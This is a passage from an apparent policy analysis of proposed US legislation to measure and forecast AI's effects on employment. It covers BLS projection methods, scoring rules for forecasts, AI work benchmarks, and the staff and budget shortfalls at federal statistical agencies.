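Trade secrets are a more serious problem. Monthly figures by task and city would show a company's rivals where its product was gaining customers. Publishing only industry totals helps, unless too few companies contribute. If only two did, either could subtract its own figure to find the other's. The agency would therefore have to withhold many of the most detailed results, even if every major provider supplied data. A delay before publication, like the 91 days in the Workforce Transparency Act, would make the remaining figures less valuable to competitors.

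People also tell chatbots about their health, their coworkers and their employers' plans, and most would not want the government to read those conversations. Chin and Richmond had ChatGPT classify the messages and never read them themselves. A company could classify messages the same way and send the government only the counts, but the agency would then have to trust the company's classifications. One solution would be to give every provider the same invented test messages, with agreed answers, and publish how often each provider's system classified them correctly.

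A mandate might also lead companies to share less. Anthropic chose to link its survey to people's use of Claude, and OpenAI chose to study freelancing with Upwork. A government form would probably require much less, and companies might decide to share nothing more. Congress could therefore require a short set of counts from the largest AI providers and leave more detailed research voluntary. Neither Senate scheme would do this, and as written, both would depend on companies continuing to share data even if the results became unwelcome.

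## Can government forecast AI's effect on particular occupations?

Title III of the PREPARE Act would have the government forecast employment in at least 15 occupations that AI may affect, give a range for each, and publish a score of each forecast's accuracy once official figures showed the outcome. BLS already projects employment in about 800 occupations, but only ten years ahead and with a single number for each. Its past projections were somewhat more accurate than a simple rule of thumb. They are little evidence of how well BLS can project AI's effects, because it cannot check the projections that allow for AI until the 2030s.

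### How BLS makes its projections

BLS first uses a macroeconomic model to project total employment. It then estimates models for about 300 industries and makes the results add up to that total, according to BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation*. Finally, it divides each industry's projected jobs among occupations using the industry's staffing pattern, which is the share of its jobs in each occupation.

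Suppose BLS expects insurers to grow from 1,000,000 jobs to 1,050,000, and claims adjusters to fall from 10 percent of those jobs to 9 percent. The number of adjusters would drop from 100,000 to 94,500, even though the industry was growing.

New technology can affect either step. It may let an industry produce the same output with fewer people, or change which people the industry needs. BLS combines all such influences in its projections, so they cannot isolate the effect of AI, according to its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*.

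The projections cover only the final year, so the current edition has figures for 2025 and 2035 but none for the years in between. BLS assumes full employment in the final year and does not try to predict recessions. It makes no short-term projections, though most states do.

### How BLS allows for AI

BLS assumes that technology will advance at about the same pace as in the past. The agency says in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that this assumption has generally worked well, partly because employers take time to fit new technology into their business. It acknowledges that AI could speed up progress and calls the uncertainty very high, but it departs from past patterns only where it finds convincing evidence of a change.

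Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics make these adjustments one occupation at a time. In the projections for 2024 to 2034, the bureau expected AI and other software to reduce the need for claims adjusters, and it expected work on AI to increase demand for computer research scientists. For information security analysts, it expected more cyberattacks to raise demand and AI tools to offset a little of the increase.

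BLS's newest *Employment Projections*, released on August 27, 2026, projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Over the same period, office and administrative jobs are projected to fall by 4 percent, or 752,100, and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 percent, both partly because of AI.

Customer service representatives are one of the largest occupations in decline. BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that their number will fall from 2,666,000 to 2,524,100, a loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5.3 percent. TechInformed reports that BLS expects better speech and language processing, along with AI, to let computers handle more customers.

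That is a loss of about half a percent a year, but the occupation may already be shrinking much faster. A year earlier, BLS's *Customer Service Representatives* put employment at 2,814,000 in 2024 and projected 2,660,300 for 2034. The new figure for 2025 is within 6,000 of the 2034 projection, so nearly all of the projected ten-year decline seems to have happened in one year. The Daily Herald, using the BLS occupational wage survey, also reported that the occupation lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025.

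Neither comparison is conclusive. BLS warns that successive editions are not always comparable, and the wage survey is one of the sources behind the projections, so it does not provide independent confirmation. But the difference matters to anyone planning training. If employment kept falling by 5 percent a year, about 1.6 million of these jobs would be left in 2035, compared with 2.5 million in the BLS projection. Because the projection is a single number, it does not show how likely the lower figure is.

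### How accurate past projections were

BLS correctly projected the direction of change for 86 percent of occupational groups from 2014 to 2024, according to its latest *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, compared with 77 percent from 2012 to 2022.

These figures are less impressive than they sound because most occupations grow in most decades. Of the 22 broadest occupational groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right about 82 percent of the time. Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy as a whole is harder, and BLS got this right only 52 percent of the time for 2008 to 2018.

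BLS also underestimated growth. It projected that occupations would grow by an average of 6.5 percent from 2014 to 2024, but they grew by 12.9 percent. It attributes the difference to the recoveries from the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic.

A fairer test is to compare the projections with a simple alternative. BLS uses a "naive" model, which assumes that every occupation will keep its current share of all jobs. Across detailed occupations, the gaps between projected and actual shares added up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive model. BLS was closer in 475 occupations and the naive model in 345.

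The research behind the BLS projections reduced the error by about 7 percent compared with the naive model. BLS did worse than that model for healthcare support workers but much better for production workers and for office and administrative staff, which suggests that its method can pick up gradual changes in staffing, including those caused by automation. The results cannot show how the method would handle the faster change that some people expect from AI.

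### What section 301 would require

Experts disagree about the size and timing of AI's effects. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* notes that some economists expect only modest effects on employment in the near term, while other economists and several leading AI developers warn of large effects within one to five years. A forecast can reflect that disagreement by giving a range instead of a single number.

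Under section 301 of the Senate bill, as introduced, the Labor Department would have 240 days to choose at least 15 detailed occupations for forecasting. It would consider how AI might change demand for each one, how many people work in it, and whether a forecast would be useful and feasible. BLS, or another body the secretary of labor chose, would publish forecasts within six months of the first list and at least once a year after that.

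Each report would forecast employment over the next two, four and eight years, normally as a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. Such a range is called a 60 percent prediction interval because the forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that employment will fall within it, with a 20 percent chance that it will be lower and a 20 percent chance that it will be higher.

The forecaster would also have to publish its data sources, assumptions and main steps, and at least one benchmark forecast made by another method. The bill suggests extending past trends or asking a language model. The benchmark is a good safeguard, because a costly official forecast is not worth much if it is no more accurate than a simple trend line. But the forecaster would choose its own benchmarks and could pick weak ones. Always including the BLS naive model among them would make that harder.

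The Labor Department would score each forecast within 120 days of the release of the necessary official data, and keep the forecasts and scores in a public archive. The main weakness is that the duty to score forecasts would end before the data for the first eight-year forecasts came out. If the bill became law in January 2027, the first report would be due around March 2028 and its eight-year forecasts would run until March 2036. Goldschlag notes that the occupational wage survey comes out in March or April of the following year, so the results would arrive in the spring of 2037, after the duty ended that January.

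On this schedule, the department would never have to score an eight-year forecast unless it published the first report early or used a faster source. Its duty to make new forecasts would end after five years, so it would probably publish four reports. Congress would have to extend the scoring period by about four years to cover them all. The department would have time to score the two- and four-year forecasts.

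### How the scoring would work

The bill requires a "proper scoring rule" but does not name one. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Counting how many outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges would not qualify, because a forecaster could get a perfect record by predicting between zero and ten million jobs every time.

One rule that does qualify is the interval score. For a 60 percent range, it is:

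score = width of the range + 5 × distance by which the outcome missed it

A lower score is better. Suppose the official forecast for an occupation is 90,000 to 110,000 jobs, a benchmark forecast is 80,000 to 105,000, and the outcome is 84,000. In thousands, the official forecast scores 20 + (5 × 6) = 50. The benchmark scores 25, the width of its range, and wins. With other outcomes, the official forecast would have won:

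| Outcome | Official forecast (90,000–110,000) | Benchmark (80,000–105,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 84,000 jobs | 20 + (5 × 6) = 50 | 25 |
| 95,000 jobs | 20 | 25 |
| 108,000 jobs | 20 | 25 + (5 × 3) = 40 |

The penalty factor of 5 gives forecasters a reason to report their ranges honestly. Raising the bottom of the range by 1,000 jobs narrows the range and improves the score by 1, but the score gets worse by 5 if the outcome falls below the range. If the chance of that is 20 percent, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which equals the gain. If the chance is lower, the forecaster can expect a better score by raising the bottom further, and if it is higher, by lowering it. The best place for the bottom is therefore the true 20th percentile, and the same reasoning puts the top at the 80th.

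If forecasts were scored in numbers of jobs, the biggest occupations would dominate the average. A 1 percent error for customer service representatives would add about 133,000 to the total, more than three times the number of word processors and typists in the country. The department could avoid this by dividing each score by the occupation's current employment.

The bill also requires a check on calibration, which means whether about 60 percent of the outcomes fall inside the 60 percent ranges. With 15 occupations, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average nine inside the ranges, but would get anywhere from six to 12 about 94 percent of the time if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes would not be independent, because a sudden improvement in AI could push many occupations below their ranges at once. The department would need several years of results, and probably many more than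 15 occupations, to tell whether a good result reflected skill or luck.

The wage survey pools three years of responses, so its estimate for May 2030 would include some answers that employers gave before March 2028. If employment fell abruptly after the first report, a forecast of little change would therefore score better than it should.

The other problem is the revision of the occupational classification due in 2028, the year of the first report. If the new system split an occupation in two, the department would have to combine the two new categories before scoring. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the agency left out occupations without an exact match when it checked its projections for 2012 to 2022. For 2014 to 2024, it estimated how the old categories corresponded to the new ones and kept every occupation. The department could use the second method for Section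 301, but some of the measured error would come from the conversion.

### Recessions, wars and pandemics

To make scoring more objective, the bill requires the forecasts to leave out "acute shocks unrelated to the economic impacts of artificial intelligence", such as recessions, wars and pandemics. A labor economist who understands call centers well has no special ability to predict a pandemic, so a score that depended on predicting one would mostly measure luck. BLS never evaluated its projections for 2010 to 2020 because COVID-19 had distorted the data for 2020.

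The exclusion also makes the ranges narrower than the real uncertainty. A worker deciding whether to retrain as a bookkeeper needs to know the risk of losing the job in a recession as well. If the department published a range of 90,000 to 110,000 without a clear warning, readers would reasonably assume it covered every risk.

Applying the exclusion afterward would be harder. If the secretary of labor decided that a shock had meaningfully distorted the results, the department would have to try to adjust for it and explain how. In the example above, suppose officials estimated that a recession had reduced employment in the occupation by 8,000. They would raise the outcome from 84,000 to 92,000. The official forecast would score 20 and the benchmark 25, so the official forecast would win. If officials put the loss at 4,000 instead, the benchmark would stay ahead. The department could therefore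 be adjusting the results used to judge its own forecast.

Some shocks would be hard to classify under the definition. If investors lost confidence in AI companies and spending on data centers collapsed, the resulting recession would be related to AI, so the forecasts should presumably have allowed for it. An ordinary recession could also push companies to replace staff with AI sooner than planned. Officials would then have to divide those job losses between the recession and AI, just as the retailer would have to divide its layoffs between falling sales and a chatbot.

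The department could limit its discretion by publishing the scores with and without the adjustment. It could also forecast each occupation's share of total employment, as BLS does when it compares its projections with the naive model. A recession that cut every occupation by 4 percent would not change any shares. Real recessions hit some occupations harder than others, so using shares would remove only part of the problem, but it would require no judgment after the fact.

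### The forecasting prize

Section 302 would add a recurring forecasting competition run by the National Science Foundation. Contestants would forecast short-term outcomes such as the share of businesses using AI, employment in an occupation, AI-related mass layoffs or AI models' test results. The foundation would release questions and score the answers at least every six months, using a proper scoring rule. It would also have to judge how informative or persuasive contestants' explanations were, for the same prize or a separate one. Only US citizens, permanent residents and companies based in the United States could win cash.

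The competition would produce a track record much faster than the official forecasts do. Within a year or two, officials could see which people and methods tended to do best, and use them for longer forecasts. However, someone can be good at predicting the next survey result without being able to predict employment eight years ahead. Even short-term questions need careful wording. A forecaster who in October 2025 correctly expected little change in businesses' use of AI would have looked badly wrong a month later, when the Census Bureau broadened its survey question.

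### Tests of what AI can do

Forecasters also need to know how much of an occupation's work AI can already do. Section 201 would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to start a prize competition for benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure AI's ability to automate or assist with tasks. The section authorizes $7 million over five years, compared with $18 million for the official forecasts and $6 million for the forecasting prize.

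The bill calls for the institute to guard against two common faults in AI tests. If test questions and answers leak into a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to do similar work. A test can also be too easy. When every leading model scores 98 percent, the test no longer shows which model is better or how fast they are improving.

The best-known occupational benchmark is GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built at OpenAI from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (*GDPval*, 2026). Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mainly digital occupations and produce work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to the research organization Epoch AI, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 percent against the professionals in December 2025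 (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025).

A score like that has a ceiling, because no model can beat the professionals more than 100 percent of the time. The testing company Artificial Analysis avoids the ceiling by ranking models against each other on the Elo scale used for chess players. In Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), Anthropic's model led GPT-5.2 by nearly 150 points, so it would win about 70 percent of their comparisons. By late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so the three are effectively tied.

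This scale can keep rising as models improve, but it compares models only with each other and no longer with a person. Leaks also remain a problem. Artificial Analysis uses 220 tasks, the same number that OpenAI has made public, and developers can practice on public tasks. Leaks probably do less damage here than in a multiple-choice test, since there is no single correct report to memorize. Section 201 would allow grants for maintaining a benchmark, which could pay for new tasks that are kept secret.

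Even a perfect test would not forecast jobs. BLS now sorts occupations into four groups by AI exposure, using three measures of what AI could do and two of what people use it for. The top group has 206 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers. BLS projects that employment will fall 5 percent in the first occupation and grow nearly 4 percent in the second. BLS stresses in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that the groups are not forecasts. They also lag behind the technology, because the three measures of what AI could do assume capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier.

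AI's effect on an occupation depends on much more than what AI can do. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, and tests establish that AI can halve the time needed for tasks that take up 40 percent of their work. An employer that uses AI could then produce the same output with 80 percent of the staff.

| What employers and customers do | Jobs |
|---|---|
| All employers use AI; customers buy the same amount | 80,000 |
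| Employers with half of the workers use AI; customers buy the same amount | 90,000 |
| All employers use AI; lower prices lead customers to buy 25 percent more | 100,000 |
| All employers use AI; lower prices lead customers to buy 40 percent more | 112,000 |

The test result is the same in every row. To choose between the rows, a forecaster would need data on how many employers use AI and how customers respond to lower prices. The bill's new survey questions would help only with the data on employers. The outcome also depends partly on business strategy. In its 2024–34 edition, BLS expected some companies to keep their own customer service centers, especially for complex inquiries, to stand out from competitors. Testing an AI model cannot show how many companies will do this.

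## Do the statistical agencies have the money and staff?

Nearly every bill would give BLS or the Census Bureau more work, and both agencies have about a fifth fewer employees than in 2024. The PREPARE Act would authorize $53.5 million over five years, but none for its new survey questions. The AWARE Act, which has advanced furthest in Congress, authorized no money when Walberg introduced it.

### What the AWARE Act would require

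The *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would amend the 1913 law that created the Department of Labor. That law calls for "full and complete statistics" on the conditions of labor and requires monthly figures on employment, pay and hours. The bill would add the use of AI to both requirements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) would have to start collecting the data within 18 months of enactment, but could choose the survey and the questions.

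The House Education and Workforce Committee approved the bill 19 to 14 on June 25, 2026, with Donald Norcross of New Jersey the only Democrat in favor, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*.

Bobby Scott of Virginia, the committee's ranking Democrat, thought the bill would waste money that BLS does not have. Scott (2026), in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. “Bobby” Scott*, argued that other agencies already do most of this work and pointed to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). He said that without extra money, BLS would have to take resources from its employment and price statistics.

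Representative Tim Walberg's office says there is "no consistent or timely method" for measuring how employers use AI or how it changes workers' tasks. The bill's findings are more qualified. They note that Census Bureau programs already cover part of the subject, and they list six things that BLS surveys were not designed to measure promptly. Other surveys cover some of the six much better than the rest.

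| Subject in the bill's findings | Existing or planned federal data |
|---|---|
| Employers' adoption of AI | BTOS, every two weeks |
| Workers' use of AI in their jobs | A Census Bureau household survey in March 2026; time-use questions planned for 2027 |
| Changes in tasks and duties | The longer BTOS questionnaire, in some years |
| Training | The longer BTOS questionnaire, in part |
| Hiring, vacancies, hours, pay and contracting | Whether AI raised or lowered a firm's total employment, from the longer BTOS questionnaire |
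| New duties, job titles and staffing needs | Whether AI created new tasks, from the longer BTOS questionnaire |

Scott is right about employers' adoption of AI. BTOS results are less than a month old, so a similar BLS survey would add little, and Walberg's complaint about timeliness is weak. Walberg has a better case on consistency, because the Census Bureau interrupted the series when it changed the survey's wording in November 2025. But a second survey with its own wording could make the data even less consistent.

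BLS could contribute more on the other subjects, especially hiring, hours and pay. But the bill as introduced would require it to measure only the "usage" of AI. The other subjects appear in the bill's findings, which are not binding. BLS could therefore comply by repeating what the Census Bureau already does, without filling the larger gaps.

The committee voted by voice to replace the original text with a substitute from Walberg, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. After the committee vote, the CHRO Association described the bill as requiring data on AI's effects on hiring, vacancies, employment, wages, hours and contracting. If the substitute made those subjects mandatory, the bill would overlap less with BTOS but cost BLS more.

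The cheapest useful approach might be for BLS to add one question to JOLTS, a survey it already runs, asking employers whether they use AI. BLS could then compare hires and layoffs at employers that do and do not. BTOS cannot provide that comparison unless the Census Bureau links it to other records.

### Fewer staff and less money

The best recent account of the agencies' resources is *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), from a project of the American Statistical Association. It reports staff losses since January 2025 at all 13 main federal statistical agencies. The figures below are for the two agencies that would do most of the work on AI.

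| | BLS | Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the end of fiscal year 2024 | 2,321 | 13,232 |
| Employees on July 1, 2026 | 1,846 | 10,683 |
| Change in staff | −20.5% | −19.3% |
| Change in budget after inflation, fiscal years 2009–2026 | −20.5% | −8.7% (regular surveys only) |
| Change the administration requested for fiscal year 2027, before inflation | −5.7% | −9.4% (regular surveys only) |

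Congress raised the BLS budget by 0.6 percent for fiscal year 2026, but after inflation the agency had about 2 percent less to spend. The administration had asked for an 8 percent cut for that year, so its 2027 request is a poor guide to what Congress will do. The Census Bureau's total budget rose by 8 percent as it prepared for the 2030 census, but the account for its regular surveys fell by 3 percent, even before inflation.

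More money alone would not quickly fix the shortage of experienced staff. Staff have to write each new question about AI, test whether people understand it, and check whether the answers are reliable. On July 1, 12 of the 36 leadership positions at BLS were vacant. Both agencies advertised dozens of jobs in the spring, but most of those at BLS were entry-level, according to Mutikani (2026) in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*.

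BLS has also been cutting what it collects and publishes. In 2025 it reduced the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It is also moving its state-level JOLTS estimates of job openings, hires, quits and layoffs from monthly to yearly. The AI DATA Act would require monthly JOLTS estimates by geographic area. BLS might meet that requirement with figures for the four large regions, but those would be of little use to local workforce boards.

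An older cut is even more relevant to the layoff disclosure bills. BLS's Mass Layoff Statistics program identified major job cutbacks and tracked their effects. BLS ended the program in 2013 because of automatic federal spending cuts and never restarted it, as Scott (2026) noted in a letter to Walberg.

### Fewer answers to the household survey

The PREPARE Act would add AI questions to five surveys, including the Current Population Survey (CPS), in which participation has already fallen. About 15 years ago, more than 90 percent of eligible households took part. By March 2026 the share had dropped to a record low of 63.9 percent, according to Scott.

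With a sample of 60,000 households, a 90 percent response rate gives 54,000 replies and a 63.9 percent rate gives about 38,300. If nothing else changes, the loss raises sampling error by about 19 percent:

√(54,000 ÷ 38,300) = 1.19

According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), the survey's sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61 percent. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 two decades ago. A net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. BLS now needs two months of data to confirm a change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate, up from one month twenty years ago.

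BLS and the Census Bureau want to let people answer the survey online, which would cost less than sending interviewers and might reach people who refuse to talk to them. But people may answer the same question differently on a screen. If the online version made unemployed people less likely to report looking for work, the unemployment rate would fall without any change in the job market.

The agencies propose a separate online test survey to measure how collecting answers online changes the results of the Current Population Survey (CPS). It would cover 45,000 households a month for about 18 months, alongside the regular CPS. They tested the online questionnaire in 2025 on 8,000 new households and 8,000 that had recently finished the CPS, but that sample was too small to measure the change. The full plan would cost about $60 million a year, more than the PREPARE Act would authorize for all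 its programs over five years.

The larger plan might also help research on AI more, by enlarging the CPS sample. BLS intends to add households from the test survey to the regular sample once online responses become part of the official CPS. If all of the roughly 40,000 eligible households joined, sampling error would fall by about 23 percent. In the earlier example of an occupation with 0.2 percent of all jobs, the smallest one-month loss BLS could detect would fall from about 18 percent to about 14 percent. BLS still could not detect a 5 percent loss. It would also need money every year to keep the larger sample.

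The two timetables could also clash. If the PREPARE Act became law and the online project started in January 2027, AI questions would be due in the CPS by January 2028 and online responses would enter the official figures in 2029. People who choose to answer online may use AI more than those who prefer an interviewer, so a jump in reported AI use in 2029 could come partly from the new method. To avoid this, the agencies could ask the AI questions in both the regular and test surveys before combining them.

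The Bureau of Labor Statistics sees AI as a topic for a larger redesign of the Current Population Survey in the coming years, after the work on online responses. The PREPARE Act would add AI questions to the survey sooner, but it would not fund the redesign or the online response work.

### Who runs BLS, and whether people trust it

President Donald Trump fired BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer on August 1, 2025, the day the agency published a weak jobs report with large downward revisions to earlier months. Trump called the numbers "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. He offered no evidence, and none has emerged since. Large revisions are a normal result of late replies from employers, as the repeated changes to the July 2023 figure showed.

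William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, led BLS for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticized the agency, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed his second choice, Brett Matsumoto, on August 7, 2026, in a 51-47 vote that also covered dozens of other nominees. Matsumoto, an inflation expert who joined BLS in 2015, told senators that career staff would approve any changes to data or methods and that BLS would explain them publicly in advance.

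Erica Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, welcomed the appointment. But she told Mutikani that she feared the administration would extend a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, to statistical agencies. People in that category are easier to fire. In June 2026 a presidential order applied the category to about 8,000 federal employees, including some statisticians in the White House Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal survey questions. Pierson and colleagues found that the order named no BLS positions.

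These concerns matter for data on AI because an official estimate of jobs lost to AI would be politically sensitive. An administration that promotes AI might want a low figure, while politicians who want to regulate it might prefer a high one. People will have less reason to trust the estimate if they think a commissioner could be fired over it.

Distrust can also make the data worse by discouraging people from responding. In March 2026, 38 percent of the farmers contacted for a federal survey of planting plans responded, down from 44 percent a year earlier. The chair of the Agricultural Statistics Board blamed a growing lack of trust between farmers and the agency. Employers could also decline to answer questions about AI and layoffs, especially if they suspected a political purpose.

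In his August 13 letter, Scott asked Walberg to hold a hearing in September on funding cuts and staff losses at BLS and two other statistical agencies. The committee does not appear to have held one. A year earlier, it had dismissed a Democratic request for a hearing on McEntarfer's firing. A spokesperson said BLS had "a long history of botching the release of jobs numbers", according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP mocks House Democrats’ request for a hearing*. Errors in releasing data would be a good reason to hold a hearing on the agency's condition, particularly before Congress gives it more work.

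The administration has also proposed moving BLS from the Labor Department to the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau. Having both agencies in one department might make their records easier to link. But Congress would have to revisit provisions that assign work to the secretary of labor, and the Commerce Department has already restricted how its statistical agencies protect confidential data.

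A June 2026 Commerce order allows the Census Bureau to withhold figures or combine them into broader categories, but bars it from adding small random errors, a method known as noise infusion. If a county had only two insurers that use AI, the bureau might use noise infusion to publish an approximate figure for their hiring. Under the order, it would have to withhold the figure or combine the county with others. That could remove some of the local detail that Clark and other witnesses asked for at the Senate hearing.

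### What the bills would pay for

The PREPARE Act, as introduced, includes $53.5 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The first of those years ended in September 2026.

| Purpose | Section | Amount authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments and workshops | 101 | $2 million |
| AI and data specialists | 102 | $6 million |
| Tests of AI's ability to do work tasks | 201 | $7 million |
| Voluntary data from companies | 202 | $7 million |
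| Employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations | 301 | $18 million |
| Forecasting competition | 302 | $6 million |
| Four smaller items | – | $7.5 million |
| Research hub, data on moves between occupations, and new survey questions | 103, 104 and 203 | None |

The PREPARE Act's total averages $10.7 million a year. In 2009 dollars, the yearly BLS budget has fallen by $122.6 million, from $597.2 million to $474.6 million. Even if BLS received all of the act's money, it would recover less than a tenth of that loss. Some of the money would go to other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation for the forecasting competition.

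The division of the money is also questionable. Forecasters need better data on which employers use AI and what happens to their workers, but the bill would give $18 million to forecasts and nothing to the surveys and linked records that could supply that data. Congress could move a few million dollars to the survey questions without raising the bill's total cost. It could also make the one-year deadline depend on an appropriation, so BLS would not have to cut another survey to meet it.

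The AI DATA Act instead authorizes "such sums as may be necessary". This avoids setting a figure that turns out to be too low, which could easily happen if BLS had to redesign JOLTS to produce results by occupation. But it gives BLS no amount to plan around, and the agency could still be legally required to run surveys without new money. It might then have to reduce the survey samples or publish less detail.

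Scott's objection to the AWARE Act therefore applies to parts of the other bills too. It is strongest where a bill would add a regular survey, and weaker where an agency already plans to do the work. For example, the Census Bureau proposed repeating its AI supplement to BTOS before Congress had passed any of these bills, so requiring it to ask those questions might cost little extra.

### The AI Workforce Research Hub

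The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The department describes it as a research and development lab that will combine public and private data on AI adoption, productivity, and changes in demand for jobs and skills. CDO Magazine reports that BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis are taking part, along with companies that will contribute previously unreleased data.

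In April 2026, Taylor Stockton, the Department of Labor's chief innovation officer, told FedScoop (2026) that the hub would open in "the coming months". It does not appear to have opened or published any research by early December, and its official page, *AI Workforce Hub*, describes its work in the future tense. The department also uses "hub" for a separate collection of material that teaches workers about AI.

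The Labor Department has made some progress on getting data from companies. Keith Sonderling, who became acting labor secretary in April, said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with "a lot of these tech companies", according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). He argued that technology companies and large employers have the information the government needs.

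Section 202 of the PREPARE Act would authorize agreements of this kind and set rules for using the data, but the department is evidently not waiting for the bill to pass.

GovAI has proposed that the hub put data on AI use, employment, wages and hiring in one secure place. It also wants the hub to support questions about AI in the CPS and about AI spending in a Census Bureau business survey, and to recruit leading economists to produce regular forecasts. Most of this depends on BLS and the Census Bureau having enough staff to supply the data.

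Section 103 of the PREPARE Act would require the department to establish the hub within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The hub would produce regular analyses, plan for a range of possible AI effects, and advise on training and unemployment policy. The requirement would last four years. Its main advantage is that a future administration could not simply abandon the hub during that time, as it could if the hub rested only on the Action Plan.

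But section 103 expressly rules out additional money for the hub. The secretary could instead pay for it with existing job training or research funds, including money that Congress had provided to BLS, whose data the hub needs. Congress could protect BLS's budget by excluding it from the funds the secretary may use.

The hub's independence is another concern. BLS publishes its figures under rules meant to protect them from political influence, but the bill does not place the hub inside BLS. In March, Sonderling said people would work "side by side with AI" and not be replaced by it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. Whether he is right is one of the questions the hub is supposed to investigate. If the hub published its methods and a fixed release schedule in advance, it would be harder for officials to delay or soften an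 unwelcome result.

Private companies could also lend employees to the hub, with or without payment from the government. An AI company's economist would bring knowledge that the department lacks, but might also study the effects of the company's own products. The bill's section on the hub has no specific rule for that situation.

Section 102 would let the department employ up to 20 specialists at a time without the usual federal hiring process. Most of their work would have to concern measuring, forecasting or preparing for AI's effects on jobs. They could serve for two years, with a possible two-year extension, and could work at the hub.

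The $6 million authorized for them would probably not pay for 20 people. Spread over 20 specialists for four years, it comes to $75,000 each per year:

$6,000,000 ÷ (20 × 4) = $75,000

That would have to cover pay and benefits for people whom AI companies also want to hire. If each specialist cost $200,000 a year, the money would pay for seven or eight of them for four years. They could help sort companies' data or build forecasting models, but BLS alone has lost 475 employees since 2024, including people who knew how to design and run its surveys.

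## What would government do with better data?

The PREPARE Act's sponsors want the government to use the new data to choose better training programs, keep more current lists of occupations that need workers, and consider a new program for people who lose work to AI. But Title IV, the part of the bill that covers these uses, would not pay for training or benefits. The Labor Department would write reports and arrange a study, and states would have to consider the new forecasts. Title IV accounts for $7.5 million of the bill's $53.5 million.

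### Training grants and lists of in-demand occupations

Section 401 of the U.S. Senate bill would give the department two years to report on how it will use the new data, AI benchmarks and forecasts to select grant recipients and measure their results. The department would not have to change how it awards grants. The report would cover the main federal job-training grants and apprenticeship programs, and would identify any laws that hinder these uses.

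The forecasts could be most useful for judging the results of training programs. Federal law rates them mainly on whether people have jobs in the year after they leave and how much they earn. A course in processing insurance claims could score well in 2027 and still prepare people for work that AI takes over in 2029. A two- or four-year forecast might warn of that. It could also show that a good program had poor results because demand for the occupation collapsed, although a bad program could blame its results on the same thing.

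Section 403 concerns the lists of in-demand occupations that states and local workforce boards keep. Federal training money generally has to go to a course linked to an occupation in demand, so these lists affect which courses people can take with it. States and boards would have to "consider" the bill's forecasts when they update their lists, starting no later than one year after the bill became law. If the bill became law in January 2027, this duty would begin by January 2028, about two months before the first forecasts were due.

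The bill has no rule for turning a forecast into a decision. If an occupation has 100,000 workers and the forecast range is 90,000 to 110,000, one state could reasonably keep it on the list while another drops it. Employers may also keep hiring in a shrinking occupation to replace people who retire or leave. Clark's board in Indianapolis would also have to work out whether a national forecast applied to its own employers.

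Hickenlooper's planned bill on regional training partnerships could help with that. He had not introduced it by the July hearing, but according to Roll Call, it would increase communication about forecasts of workforce needs and how to respond.

### How workers qualified for trade aid

Section 402 would have the Labor Department study a possible Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program. The study would have to draw on experience with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program under the Trade Act of 1974 for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. That program paid for training and help finding work, and gave workers an income while they trained.

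Workers qualified in groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*. The workers at a factory, their union, their employer or state officials petitioned the Labor Department. If the department approved the petition, each worker applied for benefits through a state agency.

Most commonly, the group had to show that a rise in imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses and to a fall in the employer's sales or production. Imports had to be an important cause, though not necessarily the most important one. Workers could also qualify in some cases if their employer had moved production abroad.

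If a furniture factory laid off 100 people, investigators would ask the company for its sales and employment figures, and could ask stores that had stopped buying its chairs whether they had switched to imported ones. They did not have to calculate that imports caused 60 of the layoffs and a weak housing market caused 40. Applying this test is easier than calculating the percentage that section 204 of the PREPARE Act would require in layoff notices, and the test would probably suit AI better.

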